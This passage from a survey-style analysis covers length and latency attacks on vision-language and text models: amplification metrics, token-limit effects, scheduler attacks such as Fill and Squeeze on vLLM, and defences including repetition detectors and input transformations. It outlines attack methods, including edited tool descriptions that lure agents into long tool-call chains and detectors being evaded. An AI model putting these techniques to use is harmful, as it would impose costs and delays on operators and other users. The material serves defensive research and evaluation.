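Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as a cost under attack divided by the same cost on matched normal input:

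$$AF_M(x^{\text{adv}}) = \frac{M(x^{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{B}(x^{\text{adv}})} M(x_0)}$$

Here $M$ is the chosen measure of resource use, such as tokens, seconds or joules. $\mathcal{B}(x^{\text{adv}})$ is a set of normal inputs for the same kind of task, which the researcher runs on the same model and hardware with the same decoding settings, batch size and load. If the attacker altered a particular photograph, the value of $M$ for the original photograph replaces the median. The factor of 51 for the padded caption of the dog on the beach was calculated this way.

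Some published ratios look like amplification factors but don't compare output under attack with normal output. ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes text models reason at great length, has a reported ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. The attack produced only 6 to 7 times as many tokens as normal requests did.

As described earlier, Gu and colleagues' rules for the comparison forbid choosing normal inputs by how long the attacked answers became and counting repeated timings as separate attacks. The rules also forbid presenting results as ratios between matched pairs when every attacked result was divided by one fixed reference value. Suppose a model normally describes a busy street in 200 tokens and an attack raises this to 400. The attack doubled the length of the answer, but dividing by a reference set's median of 40 tokens would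 give a ratio of 10, mostly because street scenes take longer to describe.

The factor is undefined if the normal cost is zero and can mislead if it is very small. When Gao and colleagues tested verbose images on BLIP-2, the average answer grew from 8.8 to 227 tokens for captions (a factor of 26), from 6.4 to 272 for questions about a picture (42), and from 5.7 to 280 for visual reasoning (49). The attack added only about a quarter more tokens to the reasoning answers than to the captions, but the factor nearly doubled because the normal answers were shorter. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the normal cost whenever it is small.

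### How the token limit affects the factor

No answer can be longer than the token limit $L$, so if the normal answer has $n$ tokens, the length factor can't exceed $L/n$. An attack that always reaches the limit has a length factor of exactly $L/n$.

In the ChronoPatch experiments, Xing and colleagues raised InternVL3's average answer length from about 244 tokens to 1,022, with a limit of 1,024. This 4.2-fold increase was almost the largest the limit allowed. The same attack could have produced at most a 2.1-fold increase with a limit of 512, and might have produced an 8.4-fold increase with a limit of 2,048 if the model had kept writing. LingoLoop's 367-fold increase likewise depended on a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

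Operators often set output limits far above what they need. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens, although typical translations are much shorter.

How many times longer an attack can make a model's answers depends on both their normal length and the length limit. BLIP normally writes captions of 10 tokens and MiniGPT-4 writes 45, so with a limit of 512 tokens, an attack can make BLIP's captions at most 51 times longer and MiniGPT-4's at most 11 times longer. Verbose images made them 32 and 7 times longer, respectively. Dividing the added length by the largest possible addition, $(n'-n)/(L-n)$, where $n$ is the normal length, $n'$ is the attacked length and $L$ is the limit, gives 61% for BLIP and 59% for MiniGPT-4, so by this measure the attack worked about equally well on both.

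### Three ways to count a success

Studies report the share of answers that reach the token limit, the share that pass a lower threshold, or the average increase in length. These measures can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose that ten pictures normally get answers of 100 tokens and the limit is 1,024. Attack A lengthens five of the answers to the limit and leaves the other five unchanged, while attack B lengthens all ten to 562 tokens. Both attacks add an average of 462 tokens, but A ranks higher by the share of answers that reach the limit, and B ranks higher by the share that pass 500 tokens.

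| Criterion | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reach the limit | 50% | 0% |
| Answers at least twice the normal length | 50% | 100% |
| Average length compared with normal | 5.6 times | 5.6 times |

Xing and colleagues use all three criteria in one study. They report average increases as their main results and define attack success rate as the share of answers that reach the limit. When they make a patch fainter, however, they accept any answer that stays above 1.3 or 2 times its normal length, so a picture can pass this stage and still count as a failed attack.

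The best criterion depends on the harm. Attacks A and B are equally expensive for an operator who pays for computation, because the operator's costs depend on the average. A person waiting for an answer needs it in time, so the better criterion there is a threshold based on a deadline.

### When a longer answer becomes a late one

Suppose that decoding takes a share $f$ of a request's normal time, and that an attack makes decoding take $A$ times as long. The remaining share, $1-f$, covers work such as encoding the picture and prefilling, which the attack doesn't change. The whole request then takes

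$$(1-f) + fA = 1 + f(A-1)$$

times as long as normal. Gu and colleagues use this formula for any system in which stages run one after another and an attack slows one of them. If the request has to finish within $D$ times its normal time, the attack causes a missed deadline only when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D-1}{f}$$

If a normal answer has 100 tokens, $f = 0.8$ and the deadline is five times the normal response time, the attacker needs $A$ to exceed 6, which means an answer of more than 600 tokens. This value of $f$ is realistic for a short caption, since BLIP-2's average response times in Gao and colleagues' experiments imply an $f$ of about 0.79.

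With a limit of 1,024 tokens, $A$ can reach 10.24. The request can then take $1 + 0.8 \times 9.24$, or about 8.4 times as long as normal, and miss its deadline. With a limit of 512, $A$ can reach only 5.12, so the request takes at most about 4.3 times as long and finishes in time. The operator can prevent the missed deadline without making the model more robust. Attack A from the table would make half of the requests late, while attack B would make none late because 562 tokens is below the threshold.

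When $f$ is small, a large slowdown in one stage may slow the whole system much less. Gu and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack on the software that a self-driving car uses to follow objects between camera frames. It slowed tracking 454-fold but the whole camera system only 28-fold. According to the formula, tracking normally took about 6% of the total time.

The worked example assumes that every token takes the same time. In practice, later tokens take slightly longer because the model reads a larger key-value cache, and all tokens take longer when the server is busy. A response that reaches the 512-token limit would miss the deadline if the time per token rose by 17%.

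### Who waits and who pays

An attacker who submits an altered picture themselves delays only their own answer, at least at first. If the service charges by the token, the attacker also pays for the extra tokens. Under a flat-rate subscription, the operator pays for them. If the attacker posts the picture online and somebody else submits it, that person has to wait and may also have to pay.

One attack usually adds little cost. At $1.50 per million output tokens, lengthening a 100-token answer to 1,024 tokens adds about 0.14 cents. A million such answers would add about $1,400, so an attacker needs many requests or a much higher token limit to do serious financial damage.

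Gu and colleagues argue that researchers should also count the resources an attacker uses, including those used on failed attempts. They separate the resources needed once to develop an attack from those needed for each use. An attack that requires a great many resources can still be dangerous, however, because someone who wants to delay a vehicle's braking may be willing to use that many for a single success.

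### Whether other users notice

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long answers alone delay other users only slightly. They ran Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on a 48-gigabyte GPU with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The server could work on 16 requests at once. The attack requests came from LoopLLM, a method that traps text models in repetition. When these requests made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, other users waited 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers and about 7% longer for each later token.

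They attribute this resilience to continuous batching. Older systems processed requests in groups and started the next group only when the longest answer had finished. With continuous batching, the server can replace a finished request after any decoding step, so one endless answer occupies only one of the 16 places, and short requests keep passing through the other 15.

Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the extra wait for a first token:

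$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{attack}}] - \mathbb{E}[W_{\text{normal}}] \le \frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

$T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server needs to process the attacker's input, and $B$ is the batch size. If prefilling takes 100 milliseconds and $B$ is 16, each attack request adds at most 6.25 milliseconds to the average wait, no matter how long its answer becomes.

This bound doesn't include answer length, but it holds only if memory is plentiful and the server isn't close to full. Long answers make both conditions harder to meet. For example, if an attack request arrives every 4 seconds and normally takes 2 seconds, such requests occupy half a place on average. If the attack makes each request last 40 seconds, they occupy 10 of the 16 places.

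In later experiments where memory did run short, Wang and colleagues sent attack requests at fixed intervals and measured how long other users waited for a first token. Engorgio, one of the attacks they tested, uses prompts designed to suppress the end-of-sequence token. ExtendAttack replaces characters in a request with numerical codes, so that the model has to write a long chain of reasoning to decode them. The table gives average waits in seconds. Its last column shows Wang and colleagues' own scheduler attack, using prompts from ExtendAttack.

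| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 16.08 |

The results for LoopLLM and ExtendAttack contradict the claim that length attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack raised the average wait from less than a tenth of a second to more than 13 seconds. Both attacks forced the server to interrupt running requests to free memory on every model. Engorgio never caused such interruptions and had almost no effect on waiting times. Long answers seem to harm other users once those answers use up the memory that requests share.

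Averages can hide how unevenly this harm falls. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model, requests waited an average of 1.07 seconds for a first token, but the reported 99th percentile was only 0.56 seconds, meaning 99% of requests waited no longer than that. Either a few requests must have waited very long, or one of the five test runs went much worse than the others. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for other users' requests, along with the number of useful requests the server completes.

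### Attacking the scheduler

Fill and Squeeze, the attack in the last column, deliberately exploits this memory shortage. Every running request keeps its key-value cache in GPU memory until it finishes. In the fill stage, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until that memory is nearly full. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests strictly in order, so if the next request doesn't fit, all those behind it wait too, even short ones that would fit.

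In the squeeze stage, the attacker sends cheaper requests that push memory use just over the limit. The server makes room by interrupting the request it admitted most recently. In current versions of vLLM, it deletes that request's cache and later recomputes it from the beginning. The attacker can therefore make the server repeat work on the whole sequence while paying for a few tokens.

The attacker can't see how full the server's memory is, but can estimate it from the time between tokens in the answers they receive, because decoding slows down as the server reads more cached data. Wang and colleagues used a server like the target to train a small model to make this estimate.

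Even with ordinary text prompts, Fill and Squeeze made the average wait 68 to 743 times longer than with no attack, depending on the model. The abstract's range starts at 75, which leaves out the DeepSeek model's result. At the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, the attacks in the table cost from 42 cents to $1.18 per run.

Timing the requests strengthened the attack much more on some models than on others. Adding Fill and Squeeze to ExtendAttack made the wait 42 times longer on Qwen3-8B but only about 21% longer on the DeepSeek model. Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts did less damage to the DeepSeek model than ExtendAttack sent at fixed intervals.

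A length attack makes one answer longer, while a scheduler attack uses long answers to exhaust shared memory. Wang and colleagues used only text requests, but an altered picture could presumably have the same effect on a model that accepts images, since such a model also stores a cache entry for each token it generates. Pictures also take up cache space because the model stores their visual tokens.

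A service can also be short of computation instead of memory. GateDrain, an attack described by Gu and colleagues, targets systems in which a small model on a device answers easy requests and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Its altered pictures make the small model uncertain, so it sends more requests to the cloud. The attack raised demand on the cloud only 2.16-fold, but in a simulation of a service near capacity, this increased the 99th percentile of other users' response times more than tenfold. A small amplification factor can therefore cause serious delays if the service has little spare capacity.

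More hardware provides some protection. When Wang and colleagues kept the strength of the Fill and Squeeze attack fixed, spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and eight GPUs neutralised it. But normal traffic also fills memory, and in a test with traffic patterns from a real service, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times.

### Token limits and the answers they cut off

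A token limit bounds decoding work directly, because the model performs one decoding step for each token. The limit works without anyone having to recognise an attack. The length attacks described so far ran with such limits, so researchers have tested this defence many times. If the operator enforces the limit, even an attacker who adapts can't exceed it within one answer.

But an attacker may be able to trigger many answers. *Beyond Max Tokens*, by Gu and colleagues, describes an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. The attacker edited the descriptions of the available tools to lead agents into long series of tool calls, which used more than 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a task up to 658-fold. A limit on each answer would not prevent this, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole task.

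Gao and colleagues argue that token limits aren't workable because valid answers vary so much in length. In their example, a model takes 10 tokens to describe a picture in one sentence and 223 to describe it in detail. This is a good argument against a single tight limit, but a limit of 512 tokens would cut off neither answer. An operator can also set a lower limit for captions than for detailed reports.

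A limit also cuts off any legitimate answer that exceeds it. In the deadline example, a limit of 600 tokens would keep every request on time but truncate a valid 800-token answer. Gu and colleagues point out that this mainly harms people with long or difficult requests. Setting a limit is especially hard for reasoning models, since nobody knows in advance how much reasoning the next question will need.

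Operators can try to avoid this problem by encouraging shorter answers. Concise CoT asks the model to reason briefly, which made responses about 48% shorter with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights, which reduced reasoning on a set of maths problems from 741 tokens to 225. Gu and colleagues don't count either method as a guarantee. The model may ignore the instruction, an attacker who controls the prompt may remove it, and an attack may overcome the learned preference for short answers.

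PD3F is closer to a direct defence. It manages incoming requests according to their likely resource use and ends excessive answers early. In tests on six models under attack, it increased the traffic the service could handle by up to 500%. Gu and colleagues don't treat this result as evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Protecting other users may also require limits on each customer. Wang and colleagues argue that capping the cache memory each customer can hold would stop any one customer from filling the server. An attacker with several accounts could get around a per-account cap. Letting short requests go ahead of a blocked one would remove much of the waiting, but long answers already in memory would still slow decoding.

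GateDrain tested such limits and found that limits on each source protected logged-in customers, but an attacker with many false identities could still overload the cloud. Adding a limit on all traffic from unidentified sources reduced the 99th percentile of response times for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it raised the share of legitimate but unidentified requests that the cloud rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

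### Detecting repetition

Many length attacks make a model repeat itself, so an operator can penalise repeated tokens or stop an answer once it becomes repetitive. Xing and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures for each of two models. They made the attacked pictures before adding the defences, so the attack could not adapt to them.

The repetition penalty shortened attacked answers considerably, but it also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. The average length of the clean answers changed by only −4% and +7%, respectively, which doesn't show whether they became less accurate.

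For early stopping, Xing and colleagues set a threshold of 30% for repeated four-token sequences in the latest 128 tokens. This shortened the average attacked answer by 27% on Qwen3-VL, where it cut off 29 of the 100 answers, and by 36% on InternVL3, where it cut off 26. The InternVL3 figures are hard to reconcile. If the attacked answers averaged about 1,022 tokens, as in the main experiment, cutting off 26 of them could reduce the average by at most about 26%.

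Even so, the detector missed roughly three-quarters of the attacked answers on a model whose attacked answers are usually very repetitive. Its 128-token window may be too short. If a model repeats a 200-token passage, the window never contains the same part twice. A larger window would catch this kind of loop, but the model would write more tokens before the detector stopped it.

An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid obvious repetition. Ni and colleagues' joint attack on pictures and prompts already mostly avoids it, and the signs that make robots deliberate can also avoid it. For text models, ReasoningBomb reports that its attack evaded detection at least 98% of the time, whether the detectors checked inputs, outputs or both.

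A detector that examines only the displayed text would miss the Hidden Tail attack, because the attack's special tokens are hidden and the reply looks normal. The operator has to check the raw tokens during decoding to notice the repetition and stop it before the model has done most of the extra work. Xing and colleagues' stopping rule could in principle catch such a run, but they tested it on attacks that produced ordinary text, not hidden tokens.

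### Changing the picture before the model sees it

An operator can compress, blur or resize a picture to try to disrupt the attacker's changes. Xing and colleagues tested four such transformations on Qwen3-VL: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, random resizing with padding, and reducing the number of colour levels. The attack alone made answers 111% longer than normal. The transformations removed about 40% to 60% of that extra length, but answers were still 45% to 68% longer than normal.

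The results for response time are less reliable than those for length. Xing and colleagues compare increases of 50% to 75% with a defence against an increase of 142% without one. The 142% figure comes from patches covering 5% of the picture, whereas the 111% increase in length matches their result for patches covering 3%. Part of the apparent improvement in response time may therefore come from comparing attacks of different sizes.

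The attacked pictures were fixed in advance, as in the repetition tests. An attacker with the model's weights could prepare for random transformations by averaging over many of them during the search. An attacker who can only send queries may not need to know about the defence. ChronoPatch keeps the patches that produce the longest answers, and if it searches on the defended service, those answers already reflect whatever the operator does to the picture.

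Attacks on other systems provide direct evidence that adaptation matters. GateDrain tested twelve ways of processing pictures as defences, including JPEG compression, noise, median filtering and random resizing. When the attacker adapted to each defence, the device again sent at least 99.8% of altered pictures to the cloud. Gu and colleagues describe this result but also write, in a summary of the same chapter, that no reviewed defence had faced an adaptive latency attacker. The GateDrain test contradicts that summary, although it involved extra work for a cloud model and not longer answers.

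### Robust encoders

A hardened vision encoder could in principle stop a length attack earlier, because a perturbation can affect the answer only by changing the encoder's output. The hardened encoders described earlier kept much more of their accuracy under attack than standard CLIP. But Malik and colleagues attacked the content of answers and scored captions and correctness. They did not test any length attacks, including ones adapted to the encoder.

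The accuracy results may not carry over to output length. A hardened encoder has to preserve the information that the model needs to recognise a dog, but a small change in the encoder's output could still affect whether the model produces the end-of-sequence token. Another reason is that developers train these encoders against small changes spread over the whole picture, typically within a budget such as 8/255, while ChronoPatch can completely replace the colours in a small area, which exceeds that budget.

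Adversarial training against slowdowns has worked for other kinds of models. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which an object detector running on a small onboard computer processed 13 frames per second under attack, and 43 after training against such attacks. In another study, similar training restored a text classifier's early stopping but reduced its accuracy on normal inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points. The equivalent for a multimodal model would be to train its encoder on pictures that lengthen answers as well as pictures that make them wrong. A fair test would run a new length attack on the finished model.

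## Why length attacks have been studied less than misclassification

To show that researchers have neglected length attacks, someone would have to count studies of length attacks and misclassification by the same rules. Two surveys from March 2026 come closest, but each covers only part of the field, and they use different counting rules.

### What the surveys include

Jain and colleagues analyse 88 works on attacks and defences for multimodal models and tabulate results for 65 of them. They sort the 65 by the attacker's main goal:

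| Family | What the attacker wants | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Wrong, misleading or attacker-chosen answers | 20 |
| Safety | Content that the model should refuse to produce | 21 |
| Control | A model that follows the attacker's instructions or misuses its tools | 14 |
| Training-time | Hidden behaviour planted through data or fine-tuning | 11 |

The counts add up to 66 because one study belongs to two families. No family covers availability, and none of the tabulated results concerns length, response time or energy, even though 58 of the 65 studies involve pictures or video. The integrity family is also broader than misclassification, since it includes attacks that make a model write text chosen by the attacker.

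One length attack does appear among the 65, as a side application. Jain and colleagues classify the manipulation attack from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) as an integrity attack. They report how often it caused hallucinations and how often it jailbroke a model, or got it to produce content it should refuse. The paper also lists denial of service and sponge examples among the attack's uses, but the survey's summary omits them.

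There are no others because Jain and colleagues include a study only if the attacker causes a wrong or targeted output, a safety violation, a loss of control over instructions or tools, or lasting malicious behaviour planted during training. Studies of attacks that only make answers longer don't qualify.

Jain and colleagues also exclude preprints that haven't passed peer review. That rule would by itself remove some length attacks, but it can't be the whole reason they are missing. VLMInferSlow, the attack that estimates gradients from token probabilities, appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, and one of its targets was Flamingo, which Jain and colleagues name as an example of a qualifying model. They also seem to have applied the rule loosely, since their reference list cites several of the included studies as preprints.

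The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers published 20 integrity attacks and no length attacks. It does show that experts could define adversarial intent in 2026 without including availability. Jain and colleagues list fairness, calibration and privacy leakage among the topics they leave out, but not availability, so they may not have considered it.

Gu and colleagues similarly judge that three surveys of attacks on vision-language models, published in 2025 and 2026, cover jailbreaks, backdoors and adversarial patches but largely omit output length and resource consumption. They had a reason to look for this gap, because their own survey is meant to fill it, but the inclusion rules in Jain and colleagues' survey support their judgement.

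*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make models use too much computation. Its table for multimodal models has 13 entries, but only six make a vision- or video-language model write longer answers: Verbose Images, its video version, VLMInferSlow, LingoLoop, RECITE and Hidden Tail. Including older captioning models would add a seventh, NICGSlowDown. Most of the others increase the work of image classifiers or object detectors. Separate tables list ten works on text models and six on reasoning models, so even within this specialised literature, multimodal models have been studied less than text models.

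The nearest thing to a direct comparison is six length attacks against 20 integrity attacks. It is rough because Zhang and colleagues include preprints, while Jain and colleagues say they exclude them. Applying the same rule to both would probably widen the gap.

### Growth since 2024

Research on length attacks has grown from a very small base. The length attacks on multimodal models described so far include two from 2024, five from 2025 and four from 2026. This isn't a systematic count, and research on attacks that cause wrong answers may have grown just as fast, so these numbers don't show that the gap is closing.

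Researchers have also begun to test whether more general attacks can lengthen a model's answers. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) presents a way to control a model's answers to many different questions about one picture, and extends it to jailbreaking, hallucination and sponge examples. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the paper reports much longer answers to new questions than earlier methods produced. A count of papers devoted to length attacks would miss such work.

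A late start explains little of why length attacks have been studied less than misclassification. Tang and colleagues trace attacks on energy use and response time to text models and others with a single type of input, and describe their spread to vision-language models as recent. But Verbose Images appeared in January 2024, within about a year of the early studies that made multimodal models give wrong answers.

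### The case for more research

A small number of studies is a problem only if length attacks deserve more. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Length attacks cause real harm.
2. Accuracy and safety scores don't reveal them.
3. Researchers should pay more attention to a harm that is real and that existing scores miss.

### Whether the harm is real

An operator could object that a well-run service can handle long answers. A token limit caps the length of each answer, and Wang, Fan and colleagues found that long answers alone delayed other users only slightly when memory was plentiful.

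There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues describe hypothetical cases in which a competitor overloads a company's servers or a dishonest provider makes its model wordy to increase customers' bills. Their main real example is the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when heavy demand from ordinary use and the computation needed for long reasoning strained the service. One of the news stories they cite is about DeepSeek limiting registrations because of a cyberattack, which is a different problem from long answers.

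The best reply is that some systems can't absorb the extra work. A server may be short of memory, or a robot may have to wait for the end of the answer before it can act. Gu and colleagues also explain why ordinary protection against denial of service may not help. Conventional attackers usually send many requests or very large ones, so operators limit the number and size of requests. A length attack can be a single normal-looking request that passes both limits. Gu and colleagues compare it to algorithmic-complexity attacks, in which a short input makes a program do far more work than usual. For example, an attacker can choose text that makes a pattern-matching program try a huge number of combinations.

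The cost of a single attack also depends on prices and limits, some of which are now high. Zhang and colleagues list output prices of $15 per million tokens for GPT-5.4 and $180 for GPT-5.4-pro. At the lower price, 1,000 extra tokens cost 1.5 cents. If the operator allowed 100,000 extra tokens, the attack would add $1.50 at the lower price and $18 at the higher one. Zhang and colleagues also report that mainstream models' context windows grew from about 500 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2025. A larger window makes longer answers possible, though operators don't have to allow them.

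The harm is therefore real under particular conditions. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that length attacks seriously threaten every service.

### Whether existing scores miss the attacks

Many length attacks also make the answer worse, so ordinary tests may already detect them. Verbose Images, for example, produced captions full of objects that weren't in the picture. A test of usefulness can detect padding too. Ni and colleagues use a five-point scale on which irrelevant content or repetition can reduce an answer's score to 2. Operators also see response times and bills, even if benchmarks don't measure them.

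An evaluator can't tell from a low score that the answer was too long, and an attacker can keep the visible answer intact, as Hidden Tail mostly did. Gu and colleagues suggest that monitors also watch for signs such as unusual timing, repetition or cut-off answers. An operator who notices a high bill learns about the problem only after deployment, whereas a benchmark should help people compare models before then.

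This premise has better support than the claim of widespread harm. Most of the benchmarks described earlier don't report length or response time, so their results can't show how vulnerable a model is to a well-disguised length attack.

### How much research would be justified

Even if both claims are true, they don't determine how much research length attacks deserve. An operator can cap the number of tokens in an answer, but no comparable setting limits how wrong or dangerous the answer can be. A misread road sign or working instructions for a weapon could do more damage than thousands of needless words. Researchers might therefore have good reason to spend most of their time on accuracy and safety.

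The argument can still hold despite this objection because it doesn't require equal effort. The value of another study also depends on how much other researchers have already done. Zhang and colleagues find few defences built specifically to stop runaway generation in multimodal models, so a few good studies could add a lot, and counting tokens in existing tests takes almost no extra work. These are good reasons to measure length routinely and test some defences against length attacks, but they don't show that the field needs as many studies of length as of misclassification.

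### Methods inherited from image classification

Any explanation of the gap rests on indirect evidence, because no one compiling these surveys asked researchers how they chose their topics. The best-supported explanation is the influence of image classification. Jain and colleagues formally define untargeted and targeted attacks by comparing the output with a correct or chosen answer, and they give class labels as examples. They add a separate objective for harmful content, but none for the resources used to produce an answer. Researchers who work from such definitions can easily measure errors but may never think to measure length.

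The reuse of older vision encoders also encourages researchers to focus on misclassification, because they can apply a familiar attack to a new multimodal model and check whether it gives a wrong answer.

Methods inherited from image classification probably help to explain the interest in wrong answers, but they don't explain why researchers took up jailbreaking more readily than length attacks. Jailbreaking doesn't exist for a model that only outputs labels, yet Jain and colleagues count slightly more safety studies than integrity studies. Researchers also already knew how to attack a model's efficiency, since DeepSloth dates from 2020 and sponge examples from 2021.

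### The lack of a single correct length

A picture can have one correct label, but good descriptions of it vary in length, so researchers need a rule for deciding when an answer is too long. This may have discouraged some of them from studying length attacks, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Excessive generation can be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues divide it into two types. In "overthinking", the model stays on the task and stops normally but writes more than is useful. In "unbounded drift", it loses the task or its normal ability to stop, often by repeating itself. They note that overthinking is harder to analyse because it can look like an extreme version of normal behaviour. They classify Hidden Tail as overthinking, but it seems to fit their definition of unbounded drift better, because the attack suppresses the end-of-sequence token and produces a long run of special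 tokens unrelated to the question.

A benchmark, however, can avoid much of this problem by comparing a model's answers to the original and altered pictures, because researchers don't need to know the ideal length to see that an answer has grown. Captions also have no single correct wording, but researchers found ways to score them.

### Dependence on hardware and settings

Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that studies of resource consumption are hard to compare, because measures such as memory use depend on the serving software, how the server groups requests, the model's numerical precision and the device. They recommend that researchers report output length and response time for the model, GPU and memory use for the hardware, and the number of completed requests for the whole service.

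Their summary shows why a common standard is necessary. Its "efficiency" column for multimodal models gives token counts for some attacks, such as 1,831 for Hidden Tail, and multiples for others, such as eight for Verbose Images. Seven of the 13 entries have no value. The same attack's effect can also vary greatly between pictures. When Ni and colleagues ran Verbose Images on MS-COCO pictures, the standard deviation in answer length ranged from 56 to 252 tokens, depending on the model.

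This evidence shows that the results are difficult to compare, but not that the difficulty kept researchers from studying length attacks. Researchers could also have avoided much of this difficulty by counting tokens and reporting the decoding settings and token limit.

### The belief that a token limit is enough

Some researchers may choose other topics because they think token limits, which every operator can set, already solve the problem of length attacks. This belief is partly correct, since a limit bounds the length of each answer. But none of the surveys measures how common the belief is, so its influence on the field is conjecture.

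Zhang and colleagues write that much of the literature treats excessive generation as a trade-off between cost and speed. Researchers therefore try to shorten the average answer to ordinary requests, and most don't test whether an attacker can make answers longer. Many people may have worked on output length without treating it as a security problem. A search for papers on adversarial attacks would miss their work, though that work also wouldn't show how well a model resists an attack.

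### The greater perceived harm of unsafe content

A model that gives instructions for a crime is more obviously dangerous than one that writes too much, so researchers, companies and journalists may consider jailbreaks more important. The survey counts fit this explanation, since safety is the largest of Jain and colleagues' four families, but researchers may have chosen the topic for other reasons.

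*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* and *Attention Hijacking* describe general attacks on a model's output that can produce both jailbreaks and sponge examples, but both papers present jailbreaking first. This order may reflect a view that jailbreaking is the more important harm.

Length attacks may also have been studied less because fewer ready-made tests were available. The manipulation attack could be tested for jailbreaking on two existing collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench, where it reportedly succeeded at least 88% and 81% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Researchers who study length have no equally established collection for multimodal models, so they have to choose their own pictures, questions and token limits. If ready-made tests attract research, early attention to unsafe content would have encouraged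 further research on it. This too is conjecture, but it could explain why length attacks are still studied less even as more researchers recognise the risk.

### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

Security practitioners have given the risk more prominence than surveys of vision-language attacks have. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists ten major risks for applications built on language models. The first edition, from 2023, included "model denial of service". The 2025 edition replaced this with the broader category "unbounded consumption", which covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without adequate control.

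The category includes financial harm as well as loss of service. In "denial of wallet", for example, an attacker runs up the bill of a company that pays for each use of a model. The category also covers floods of requests and attempts to copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers. OWASP's recommendations include timeouts, monitoring, and limits on input size, request rates and resource use.

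A length attack fits this OWASP category because one request can consume far more than the operator expects. But OWASP defines the risk by the application's lack of control over use, and many of its examples don't require an adversarial image. The category is a reason for operators to limit and monitor consumption, but it doesn't include a procedure researchers could use to measure how easily an altered image can lengthen an answer.
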